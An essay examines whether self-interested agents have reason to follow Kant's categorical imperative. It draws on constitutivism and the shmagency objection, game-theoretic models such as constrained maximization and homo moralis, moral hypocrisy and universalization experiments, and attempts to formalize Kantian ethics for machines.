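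This deals with the unwanted thought but not with Williams's worry about integrity. Suppose the husband is the ship's captain and has a duty to get the passengers off first. Herman and Baron can let him act from love only as long as his duty permits, while Williams thought a man might reasonably put his deepest attachments first. Kant cannot concede this without giving up the priority of the moral law.

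### Agents and shmagents

The knave will not accept a limiting condition unless someone can show him that it binds him. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard tried to show that he accepts it simply by acting. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "teacher", "mother" or "friend". Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
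3. A person could give up any one of these identities, but if she had none at all, she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs an identity because she is a reflective being, which is what Korsgaard means by her humanity. So if she values any of her identities, she must also value her humanity.
5. Other people have the same humanity, so she must value it in them too.

The last step depends on Korsgaard's claim that reasons are essentially public. Without that claim, an egoist could value his own humanity because it is his. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* argues that two of her main arguments fail to give an ethics of autonomy the foundation she thinks they do.

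Philosophers call theories of this kind constitutivist because they derive norms from what it is to be an agent. If Korsgaard's version were true, every being that could deliberate would be committed to the moral law, even a very intelligent machine. Many writers on AI, however, think that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

David Enoch replied in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) with the "shmagent", a being who is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist thinks all agents have. If he is told that he is not acting unless he has this aim, he will say that he is happy not to act. *New Shmagency Worries* explains the objection by comparing chess with "shmess", a slightly different game. Someone who ignores the aim of chess is not playing chess, but he may be playing shmess, and the rules of chess cannot give him a reason to prefer chess.

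Luca Ferrero and David Velleman reply that nobody can opt out of agency as one can opt out of chess. A chess player can leave the game and think about what to do instead. But someone who asks why he should be an agent is already looking for reasons and weighing them, which only agents do. He can end his agency by killing himself or suspend it by going to sleep, but he exercises it in choosing to do either.

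Enoch does not think this is enough. A man forced to play chess for the rest of his life might still have no reason to try to win. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from, and that Enoch's objection is weaker than most people suppose. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. That seems possible, since a country's laws can bind a man who has no particular reason to live there.

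Constitutivists still have to derive morality from agency. Some critics object that they use "agency" in a thin sense when they argue that nobody can escape it, and in a richer sense when they derive moral norms from it. In the thin sense, an agent has ends, asks for reasons and weighs them, and Hume's knave does all of this well. The moral law might follow from a richer sense, in which an agent fully acts only on maxims that everyone could share. But the knave can decline to be an agent in that sense and still deliberate about which exceptions are safe to take.

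## Self-interested and Kantian players in games and experiments, 1986–2025

From the 1980s, some philosophers and economists asked whether Hume's knave would achieve his existing aims better if he stopped pursuing them directly. They used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

### One trade and no second meeting

Suppose Anna and Ben agree to swap goods by leaving parcels in two lockers. They will never deal with each other again, and nobody else will hear how the swap went. Each can fill the parcel as promised, which game theorists call cooperating, or leave it empty, which they call defecting. Neither knows what the other has done. Anna's payoff comes first in each pair below.

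| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. She does better by defecting whatever he does, and so does he. They end up with 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Hobbes's warning to the Foole that a cheat loses his future dealings doesn't apply here, because Anna and Ben have no future dealings.

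### Constrained maximizers

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) compared two kinds of player. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever gives him the most. A constrained maximizer passes up a gain for a fair outcome that benefits everyone, but only with people he expects to do the same. He defects against everyone else to avoid being exploited.

Gauthier argued that a self-interested person would choose to be a constrained maximizer, who cooperates with people he expects to cooperate, if others could tell whether he was one. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes two opposing arguments that Gauthier considers about "transparent" agents, whose dispositions everyone can see. One favours straightforward maximizers, because they gain more by defecting whenever others cooperate. Gauthier rejects it because constrained maximizers will not cooperate with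 someone they know will defect, so a straightforward maximizer never gets the chance to earn the payoff of 5 for defecting against them.

Real people are only partly transparent. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for one of his own kind and cooperates with a cheat. In all other meetings, both players defect and get 1. With the payoffs above:

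1. A constrained maximizer gains 2 when he meets and recognises another, and loses 1 when a straightforward maximizer takes him in. He can expect 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.
2. A straightforward maximizer gains 4 when he takes in a constrained one. He can expect 1 + 4*rq*.
3. Constrained maximizers therefore do better when *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + 3*r*)/2*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must be more than two and a half times as likely to recognise one another as to be deceived by a cheat. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, they must be more than six and a half times as likely.

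In his own example, Gauthier sets the best payoff at 1 and the worst at 0, with 2/3 for mutual cooperation and 1/3 for mutual defection. The condition then becomes *p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*. If the population is evenly divided, *p* is 2/3 and *q* is 1/5, a constrained maximizer can expect 37/90 and a straightforward one 36/90, so constraint is slightly better. With the same *p* and *q*, it is no longer better once the share of constrained maximizers falls below three in seven. A single constrained maximizer among cheats does worse than they do, so Gauthier's argument cannot explain how self-interested people would begin to cooperate. It also gives a knave who is unusually good at passing for honest no reason to constrain himself, because he can cheat far more often than the rate *q*.

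A more basic objection is that a disposition can be useful without making every act that comes from it rational. Suppose Anna has become a constrained maximizer, and Ben, seeing this, has filled his parcel. Anna has already benefited from her disposition. If she now leaves her own parcel empty, she gets 5 instead of 3, and nobody will ever know. Parfit imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats won't work on him. It was rational to take the drug, but this does not make what he does under its influence rational.

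Gauthier replied that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. But he was trying to answer someone who judges everything by its benefits to himself, and his reply doesn't show that person any benefit in filling the parcel. If Anna's disposition is so firm that she cannot leave the parcel empty, she has bound herself and no longer has to decide whether to fill it. If she still has a choice, she seems to be in the same position as the Foole. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing rational cooperation as constrained maximization.

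In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden accepts that constrained maximization departs from conventional game theory, but finds it similar to some older accounts of how people coordinate. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low". They do well if both choose high, less well if both choose low, and get nothing if their choices differ. Almost anyone would choose high, yet conventional theory cannot rule out low, since low is the best choice for a player who expects the other to choose it. People seem to ask what *we* should do and then do their part. A constrained maximizer may reason the same way, though in Hi-Lo nobody can gain by failing to do their part.

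Self-interest is still the determining ground of Anna's disposition, even if she does not think about it when she fills the parcel. Gauthier shows that an agent can sometimes serve her interests by leaving them out of her deliberations, but she has a reason to do so only because she expects to gain on the whole.

### Players that read each other's programs

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson wrote players of this kind as computer programs. A program can be truly transparent because another program can read it before deciding what to do. Danielson's players included unconditional cooperators; conditional cooperators, which cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them; and "reciprocal cooperators", which cooperate only when they must do so to get cooperation in return. Reciprocal cooperators therefore defect against unconditional cooperators.

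With the payoffs above, a reciprocal cooperator gets 5 from an unconditional cooperator, while a conditional cooperator gets 3. The two do equally well against each other and against cheats. Danielson concluded that a rational player would be a reciprocal cooperator. This is awkward for Gauthier, since the reasoning that was supposed to lead self-interested people to morality also seems to lead them to exploit unconditional cooperators.

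Conditional cooperation also raises a technical problem. If Anna's program runs Ben's to predict its move, and Ben's program does the same with hers, neither will ever finish. Moshe Tennenholtz avoided the problem in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input. Suppose both submit the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Anna submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once.

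This kind of cooperation is fragile, because one extra space makes two programs differ. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, so differently written programs can cooperate too. One of their programs also defects against an unconditional cooperator, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

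Tennenholtz's players don't need morality. Each submits the program that gets them the most, given what the other has submitted. If Ben's program always defects, Anna can't do better than to submit one that always defects too, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The program also carries out Anna's decision for her, so she can't reconsider when Ben's parcel turns out to be full.

### Homo moralis

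Gauthier's player cares about his own payoff and changes how he pursues it. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull changed what the player wants. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, define a player whose utility is

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) · π(*x*, *y*) + κ · π(*x*, *x*).

Here *x* is her own strategy, *y* is the other player's, and π is her own material payoff. The term π(*x*, *x*) is what she would get if the other player also played *x*. The number κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, is her "degree of morality". If κ is 0, she is *homo oeconomicus*, the self-interested agent of economics textbooks. If κ is 1, she is what Alger and Weibull call *homo kantiensis*, who cares only about what would happen if everyone acted as she does.

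Suppose Anna has this utility function and is sure that Ben will cooperate. If she cooperates too, both terms use a payoff of 3, so her utility is 3. If she defects, she gets 5 but would get 1 if Ben defected too, so her utility is 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. She cooperates only if κ is above 1/2.

If she is sure that Ben will defect, cooperating is worth 3κ to her and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates if κ is above 1/3. A player with κ at 0.4 would therefore defect if she expected Ben to cooperate and cooperate if she expected him to defect, which is the reverse of what a constrained maximizer does. This happens because cooperating lowers her own payoff by 2 if Ben cooperates but by only 1 if he defects, while universal cooperation is better than universal defection by 2 in either case.

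Players may also randomize, for example by rolling a die to decide whether to cooperate. A formula that Alger and Weibull derive implies that, in this game, two players with the same κ never cooperate if κ is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. In between, they cooperate with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), so at κ = 1/2 they cooperate two times in three.

Alger and Weibull arrived at this utility function by asking which preferences would survive if people with higher material payoffs had more descendants or imitators, rather than choosing it because it seemed Kantian. In their model, people meet in pairs without knowing each other's preferences, but those with the same preferences may meet more often than by chance, as relatives or neighbours do. The "index of assortativity", σ, is the probability that someone with very rare preferences meets another person who shares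 them. For siblings who each inherit their preferences from one parent at random, σ is 1/2, because if one child inherits a rare preference from a parent, the other has an even chance of inheriting it too.

Their main result is that the stable degree of morality equals σ. Suppose almost everyone plays *y* and a few newcomers play *x*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and an established player the rest of the time. His average payoff is (1 − σ) · π(*x*, *y*) + σ · π(*x*, *x*), which is the utility function of *homo moralis* with κ = σ. If the established players already maximize this quantity, newcomers can't do better by behaving differently. The proof assumes the established players have a unique best choice, and it does not rule out newcomers who have other preferences but behave the same way.

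The result depends heavily on how people meet. If they meet at random, σ is 0 and the model favours plain self-interest. If they tend to meet their own kind, and one person's payoff depends on what the other does, it usually favours some morality. This could explain why people ask "what if everyone did that?", but it would not show that they ought to ask it. Kant would add that a requirement cannot be a practical law if its strength depends on who meets whom.

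*Homo moralis* also universalizes without giving up self-interest, because π is still her own payoff. She asks what *she* would get if everyone acted as she does, which is how Schopenhauer thought Kant's test worked. This is hard to notice in the prisoner's dilemma, because Ben would get the same payoff. But Schopenhauer's strong man, who will never need help, would lose nothing if everyone refused to help. Even with κ at 1, maximizing his own universalized payoff would give him no reason to help anyone.

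If Anna's degree of morality, κ, is 0.6, she cooperates with a cooperator when cheating would bring her 5, but not when it would bring her more than 6. Kant would say that she makes duty conditional on how much she gives up by doing it. *Homo kantiensis* also looks for the strategy that would give the highest payoff if everyone used it, whereas Kant asks only whether a maxim can be a universal law, and many maxims can. Economists have since trained language models on these utility functions.

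### Batson's coin

These models show how different kinds of players would behave, but not which kind people resemble. In the 1990s the American psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues began to test whether people who choose a fair procedure also accept its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* calls their set-up a twist on the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say.

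*In a very different voice* (1997) reports three small studies by Batson's team of 80 female undergraduates. Each participant assigned one of two tasks to herself and the other to another participant. One task had a positive consequence for the person doing it, and the other was dull. When the experimenters did not mention morality, 16 of 20 women took the better task, though only one of the 20 later said this was the moral thing to do. In the next study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 women flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task.

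If ten people each flipped a fair coin, nine or more would win only about 1% of the time. So some of the women almost certainly ignored the coin or fudged the result, but since about five of the ten should have won honestly, we can't tell which ones did. In a third study, the women could let the experimenter assign the tasks instead, and they were significantly more likely to accept this when it gave them the better task. They resemble the Anna who supports the nurse's rule until the charts go against her.

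Perhaps the women misread the coin in their own favour. In a follow-up, *Moral Hypocrisy*, the experimenters labelled the coin so that nobody could misread it, and the result was still unfair. It became fair, with half of the participants taking the better task, when they flipped the coin in front of a mirror, which made them compare their conduct with their standards. But when nobody had reminded them of moral standards beforehand, the increased self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit their conduct, and they behaved worse.

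Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, concluded that his team had found little evidence of "moral integrity", the motive to actually be moral, and considerable evidence of "moral hypocrisy", the motive to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifice if possible. This conclusion fits the totals but may not fit each person. A participant might flip the coin sincerely hoping to win, and look for an excuse only after she loses. She would be weak or self-deceived, but she would not have planned to cheat.

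A later paper with a similar title, *Moral hypocrisy*, tested whether hypocrites deceive themselves or knowingly manage other people's impressions. Its three studies used a dictator game and had 256 participants in total. People were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide their payoffs only if they could fudge the result, which suggests they knew what they were doing. This supports the basic finding in a larger sample but makes self-deception a less likely explanation of it.

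The coin studies make it harder to infer that people who support fair rules are willing to be bound by them, but they do not show that nobody is. The first samples were very small, the participants were students, and the only harm was some boredom for a stranger.

### Judging by universalization

People may apply a test like Kant's when they judge an action, regardless of how they act when their own interests are at stake. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, using cases in which an act is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. In one case, 20 people on holiday fish in a lake. A new hook lets anyone catch far more fish. It does no harm if fewer than three people start using it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that no one else will.

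In one version, nobody else wants to use the hook. In another, everyone else would like to use it but has decided not to because they are worried about the fish. John's act does no harm in either version, yet among 608 participants, 76 per cent of those who read the first version found it acceptable, against 44 per cent of those who read the second. Levine and colleagues take this to show that some people ask what would happen if everyone felt *free* to use the hook. This is a better test than asking what would happen if everyone used it, which would also make it wrong to become a dentist, since nobody would be left to do other work.

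Their model compares the outcome if nobody acts with the outcome if everyone who is interested acts. The worse the second outcome is than the first, the less likely people are to find the act acceptable. A rival explanation is that participants saw the others holding back and inferred a norm against the hook. To test this, Levine and colleagues told 250 people that all the others would use the hook if they felt free to, but were committed to traditional methods. When overuse would destroy the fish, 51 per cent found John's act acceptable, compared with 93 per cent when no amount of use could do harm. The others held back in both versions, so a norm against the hook cannot explain the difference.

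Another of their studies bears on self-interest. John now runs a motorized tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil, which would also benefit the fishermen. If too many people use it, the fish will die, but his tours will go on as before. Someone judging the act by John's own universalized payoff, as *homo moralis* would, should find it acceptable however many people want the oil. But 71 per cent found it acceptable when few people wanted the oil and 42 per cent when many did, much the same pattern as with the hook.

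A separate group of participants confirmed that they understood the stakes. Eighty-eight per cent thought that John would be no worse off if everyone used the oil, but only 14 per cent thought that everyone together would be no worse off. Ninety per cent thought that John would be at least as likely as before to achieve his goal. His maxim would therefore pass Kant's test on the practical reading, since it does not defeat its own purpose when everyone acts on it. The participants who objected were counting the fishermen's losses. Their judgments fit Schopenhauer's account of the test badly, and these participants were closer to asking which rule would be best for everyone than whether a maxim contradicts itself.

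Not everyone judges this way. In one study, 350 people each judged John's act for six different numbers of interested fishermen. Of these, 55 per cent always found it acceptable and 18 per cent never did. Only 27 per cent changed their answers with the number, mostly at the point where harm would begin. Levine and colleagues excluded many participants, including half of those in this study, for failing questions about the story, so people who read less carefully may judge differently.

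Levine and colleagues also told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to call this okay if no other child wanted a stone. The effect was modest, and about four in five of the children who heard both versions of a story gave the same answer to both. Among the rest, 26 changed their answer in the expected direction and 11 in the other. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that people reach this kind of reasoning only as adults, usually after studying philosophy.

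None of these participants stood to gain or lose from their answers. Levine and colleagues tested how people judge, while Batson tested what moves them to act, a distinction Kant drew in his early lectures. A person can sincerely condemn John and still take the better task after losing the coin toss.

### Estimating a degree of morality

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, tried to measure κ in 136 participants at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Each participant played six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. They said what they would do as first mover and as second mover, and what they expected others to do. They earned €18.80 on average.

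In one trust game, the first player can keep things as they are, which gives both players 30, or invest. If she invests, the second player can share the proceeds, so that both get *R*, or keep them, which leaves him with 90 and her with 10. Suppose Anna is certain that Ben would keep the proceeds, though she would share them in his place. If she cares only about the payoffs she expects the two of them to get, raising *R* from 50 to 70 should not affect whether she invests, because she does not expect Ben to share. A Kantian Anna also considers what would happen if both of them invested and shared. Setting aside any dislike of ending up behind, she invests if κ is at least 1/3 when *R* is 50, or at least 1/5 when *R* is 70. If her choice changes with *R*, that is evidence of universalizing that a dictator game could not provide.

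Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated κ together with participants' dislike of being worse off than the other player and their dislike of being better off. They excluded 24 participants whose choices gave extreme estimates. For the remaining 112, the median κ was 0.10 and the mean 0.13. When they sorted people into two or three types, every type had a κ of about 0.1, or 0.15 at most, and no type was purely selfish. When they assumed that people dislike risk, the estimates rose to around 0.2.

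A κ of 0.1 is far below the 1/2 that Anna needed to cooperate with a cooperator. The average participant also disliked being ahead, with an estimated weight of 0.24 on the difference in payoffs. With both concerns, Anna would still be slightly better off defecting against Ben, with a utility of 3.4 instead of 3. In the sequential prisoner's dilemmas, participants cooperated with a cooperator 31 per cent of the time and with a defector only 6 per cent of the time.

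It is also uncertain how much κ, the Kantian term, adds to the explanation. It improved the model's fit to the choices van Leeuwen and Alger used to estimate it. But when they predicted each person's choice in one game from that person's choices in the other 17, adding κ to the dislikes of being behind and being ahead raised the success rate only from 55.2 to 55.5 per cent. Pure self-interest predicted 48.8 per cent of choices correctly. By a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters, the best model included κ for 21 of the 112 people and the dislike of being ahead for 77. Pure self-interest was best for another 21. The Kantian term improved prediction more in some models that assumed a dislike of risk, so the evidence for it depends partly on that assumption.

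### Different motives for the same choice

Such estimates depend on what players can reveal in the games. Suppose Anna knows what Ben will do in the original prisoner's dilemma. Five kinds of player in her position would choose as follows.

| Anna is | If Ben will cooperate | If Ben will defect |
|---|---|---|
| A straightforward maximizer | Defects | Defects |
| A constrained maximizer | Cooperates | Defects |
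| *Homo moralis* with κ = 0.4 | Defects | Cooperates |
| *Homo moralis* with κ = 0.6 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| An altruist who counts Ben's payoff at 0.8 of her own | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The altruist and the more moral *homo moralis* behave identically here, though the altruist cares what happens to Ben and *homo moralis* cares what she would get if he copied her. Van Leeuwen and Alger's trust game can distinguish these two, but it can't distinguish *homo moralis* from a woman who invests and shares because she thinks people ought to, and who never considers her own universalized payoff. If her choices change with *R* in the right way, the model will assign her a positive κ too, because κ summarizes her choices over a range of payoffs and doesn't identify her determining ground.

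Some other motives are also hard to exclude. The participants in Tilburg were anonymous, so they had little reason to worry about what others would think of them, but they may still have wanted to think well of themselves. Van Leeuwen and Alger did not include guilt or concern for one's image, and they suggest that later studies compare both with Kantian concern.

An experimenter can learn more by changing what a person stands to gain, as the corrected charts did for Anna. Batson's participants accepted the experimenter's assignment more readily when it favoured them, so their own advantage affected what they did, whatever they said about fairness. If the advantage had made no difference, a motive the experimenter did not vary, such as fear of shame, could still have explained their conduct.

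## Programs built on the categorical imperative, 2000–2026

People in machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that act on moral principles, keep returning to Kant partly because a programmer can write down a maxim and have a machine act on it, whereas an experimenter has to infer a person's maxim from what the person does. Kant's test also contains no list of duties, so a program that could run it might derive that lying promises are wrong even though nobody had entered a rule against them.

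Some researchers in the field require less. In *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) describe a "Moral Turing Test" that Allen, Varner and Zinser discussed in 2000. A machine passes if people who talk to it about morality cannot reliably tell it from a human. Hume's knave would pass, since he can talk about honesty as well as anyone.

### Maxims as rules

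The philosopher Thomas Powers made one of the first proposals for a Kantian machine. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), he suggested that a machine could express its maxim as a rule, test the rule for consistency, and class the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), he compared three views of how the test might work, each of which has a difficulty.

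On the simplest view, the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts. Powers warned in 2005 that such a test of maxims may be vacuous, because it may forbid only those that obviously contradict themselves. "I will borrow money on a false promise whenever I am short" contains no contradiction, and neither does the statement that everyone does this. A contradiction appears only when we add that lenders notice how borrowers behave and stop trusting them. Powers thought subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules might help, but somebody has to choose them, and that choice may determine the verdict.

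The machine could instead reason as people ordinarily do, drawing conclusions that it withdraws when it learns more. A lender believes a borrower who shows her a payslip, and stops believing him when she finds out that he forged it. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because adding a premise can remove a conclusion. It suits the practice of promising, which continues despite occasional lies, but it makes every verdict provisional, since one more fact might turn a permissible maxim into a forbidden one. Kant gives no way to tell when the machine has enough facts.

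Powers also considered treating moral deliberation like belief revision, in which people fit new information into what they already believe. The machine would accept a maxim that cohered with its other maxims, perhaps after giving some of those up. But the result depends on which maxims the machine starts with. The knave's maxims cohere very well, so if the machine started with those, coherence would give no reason to replace them with honest ones.

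### Whether anyone may build a Kantian agent

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens asked whether Kant's own principles would permit anyone to build a machine that is rational and free in Kant's sense, and so able to do wrong. He thought machine ethicists did not want such a machine, since their goal was a robot that always acts ethically. They would also have to give it rights. White quotes and answers Tonkens's argument in *Autonomous Reboot*.

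Tonkens's main charge was that the makers of a machine designed to follow the categorical imperative would themselves violate it. All their reasons for building the machine would concern human purposes, so they would be treating it merely as a means. They would also be hypocrites, because they would ask it to follow rules that did not permit its creation. The machine could work this out and would then have to regard its own existence as "morally abhorrent".

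The charge about means seems too broad, since parents often have children for their own reasons and Kant does not conclude that this is wrong. He says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:280–281) that parents bring a person into the world without his consent and therefore owe it to him to make him content with his condition, as far as they can. By the same reasoning, engineers who built a free and rational machine would take on duties to it. Tonkens would be right about the engineers if they planned to sell the machine, or to erase it the first time it refused an order. But even then the machine would have no reason to find itself abhorrent, just as a child whose father tricked her mother into marriage does nothing wrong by being alive.

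White replies that Kant asks people only to act in agreement with their conscience, so engineers who build the machine in good conscience, and leave it free to follow its own, do not violate the moral law. This defence is weak because Kant allows that people can be mistaken about their duty, and a slave-owner may have had a clear conscience.

White also draws on Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that it does not matter what kind of body a moral agent has. This fits Kant, who addresses his law to every rational being. Versenyi also argued, less convincingly, that if human beings can further moral ends by building moral robots, they would neglect one of their natural gifts by not doing so. Kant's duty to develop one's talents leaves people free to choose which ones to develop, so it does not require anyone to build robots. Versenyi conceded that no one could make such a robot perfectly safe,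 because its makers would have to give it almost infinite knowledge of what is good or harmful in any situation.

### Causal models and theorem provers

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) formalized the formula of humanity and wrote software that applies it. They observed that Powers had not worked out a formal system and that the formula of universal law remained an open problem. To use the software, a modeller lists the available actions, their consequences, the people they affect and the agent's goals, then records what causes what and marks the effects on each person as good or bad. The program checks whether everyone whom an action treats as a means benefits from at least one of its goals and is harmed by none.

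Lindner and Bentzen give two readings of "treated as a means". The narrower one requires that something affecting the person help to bring about the agent's goal. The wider one requires only that a direct consequence of the action affect her. Suppose a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The narrower reading permits the diversion because that person's death does not help to save the five, while the wider reading forbids it.

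Lindner and Bentzen's program forbids Bob to kill himself to escape pain but allows him to have a leg amputated to save his life. The goal of the suicide is Bob's death, which they hold cannot benefit him because he will no longer exist. If a modeller thought death would be a relief to Bob and marked it as good for him, the same program would permit the suicide. The modeller therefore has to settle the disputed question of whether death can benefit Bob before running the program.

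The definitions also imply that Kant's shopkeeper may not sell to a child at a fair price if his only goal is to keep his trade. The price affects the child and helps him achieve his goal, but the goal benefits only him, so the program would classify him as treating her as a means and not as an end. To get Kant's verdict that the shopkeeper does what duty requires, the modeller would have to add the child's fair treatment to his goals.

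Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, start from the agent's reasons. Like instructions to a machine, reasons have a conditional form, as in "if I am short of money and a lender will believe me, I will promise to repay". Hooker and Kim derive ethical principles from the formal properties that reasons must have to be coherent, and write these principles in quantified modal logic, which can express what is possible or necessary for everyone. The programmer still has to state the machine's reasons.

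They have also argued that a truly autonomous machine could not be unethical, because ethical obligation is part of the idea of autonomy. This argument resembles Korsgaard's attempt to derive morality from agency, and it is also open to Enoch's shmagency objection. A machine that failed to count as autonomous might still be very good at achieving the goals its makers gave it.

Singh returned to the formula of universal law in 2022. Olson reports in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) that Singh used the practical reading of the test, on which a maxim fails if universalizing it would defeat its purpose. Singh expressed duties in a logic of what one ought to do given certain conditions, and tested the theory in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct and check proofs. Isabelle can confirm that a verdict follows from its premises, but people have to supply the maxim and the facts, and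 it cannot check whether these are accurate.

### The Formula of the Universal Law Logic

Olson, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, presented the Formula of the Universal Law Logic in April 2026. It also uses the practical reading, but it spells out what the agent wills and what causes what. Its main expressions are:

- *Does*(*a*, *b*): agent *a* does action *b*.
- *Wills*(*a*, φ): agent *a* wills that φ be true.
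- *Causes*(φ, ψ): doing or omitting the action in φ makes ψ true.
- *For*(φ, ψ): the maxim of doing or omitting the action in φ in order to achieve ψ.

Several rules connect these expressions. An agent who wills something does not also will its opposite, and she wills whatever it implies. If she acts on a maxim, she takes the action to be a cause of the maxim's purpose. Only a living agent can will anything. Kant's maxims include the circumstances of the action, but Olson leaves them out because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. For example, a borrower could limit his maxim to lying to bald lenders on Tuesdays.

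A maxim is permissible if an agent can will both the maxim and its universal version without contradiction. In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to repay Jan. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Karli's maxim is *For*(*Does*(Karli, falsePromise(Jan)), HasTravelMoney(Karli)).
2. Replacing the names with variables gives the universal law that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.
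3. Suppose Karli wills this law. Somebody else wants travel money too, so she wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
4. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so she wills a world in which nobody believes them.
5. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, so she wills that her promise to Jan will not get her the money.
6. Suppose she also wills to act on her maxim in that world. She then wills that her promise *will* get her the money.
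7. She cannot will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 each use a fact Olson had to supply. The logic's other two test cases, murder and refusing to help, need two facts each.

| Maxim | Facts supplied | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | Someone else wants travel money; a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it; people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones | The promise will and will not get Karli the money |
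| Murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it | Someone else wants to be hired over Karli; a murderer can keep the job only if nobody murders her | The murder will and will not secure the job |
| Never help anyone, so as to have time for leisure | Everyone wants leisure; nobody can live without help from someone else | Karli is and is not alive |

None of these facts is a moral rule, so Olson does derive moral verdicts from premises about agents and causes. In the logic, contradictions about the maxim's own purpose give perfect duties, while contradictions about something every agent must will give imperfect ones. Because the logic evaluates actions together with their purposes, it can forbid Karli to cut Jan open to get a job but allow a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save his life.

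### How much the supplied facts decide

Taken literally, the supplied fact about trust means that a single false promise anywhere stops everyone from believing promises. This is false, since lenders go on believing borrowers even though some people make false promises. It also makes the universal law unnecessary. Karli's maxim already implies that she makes a false promise to Jan, which would stop everyone from believing promises and keep her from getting the money. The contradiction therefore follows even if nobody else ever lies. Under the formulas, Karli's lie is wrong because it defeats itself in the real world, whereas Kant's borrower expects to succeed because most other people are honest. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". The proof about murder does not have this problem, since Karli can murder Jan without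 anyone murdering Karli.

The proof about helping relies on the rule that only a living agent can will anything, but its formulas do not specify when the agent is alive. Kant describes a man who refuses to give false testimony although his sovereign will execute him for it. If we add the fact that he will die for refusing, his maxim implies both that he is alive, because he wills something, and that he is dead. The logic would then forbid him to refuse. Adding dates would solve this, since he is alive when he refuses and dies afterwards, but it would also weaken the case against Karli. She needed help as a baby, yet she might still will that nobody help anyone from now on, like the man who would rather drown alone.

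Someone also has to describe the action. Olson admits that Karli's maxim of murder might pass if Karli described the murder as destroying a collection of cells, and that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgment.

Permissions are harder to establish than prohibitions. A computer can prove that a maxim is forbidden if it finds a contradiction, but to prove that one is permissible, it has to show that no contradiction exists. No procedure can always do this in a logic that contains first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Olson treats any maxim that one cannot prove permissible as impermissible, so a machine that followed the logic strictly might have to refrain from many harmless actions.

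### Whether passing the test is acting from duty

Olson wants machines to do the right thing for the right reasons, and objects that rules about actions alone cannot distinguish a company that reduces pollution out of duty from one that does so for public relations. The expression *For* records the agent's purpose, but Kant's sympathetic philanthropist and his dutiful one differ only in why they adopt their purpose, so their maxims would have the same formula in the logic. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices to keep his customers, would also pass the universalization test, because fair prices would still keep his customers if every shopkeeper charged them.

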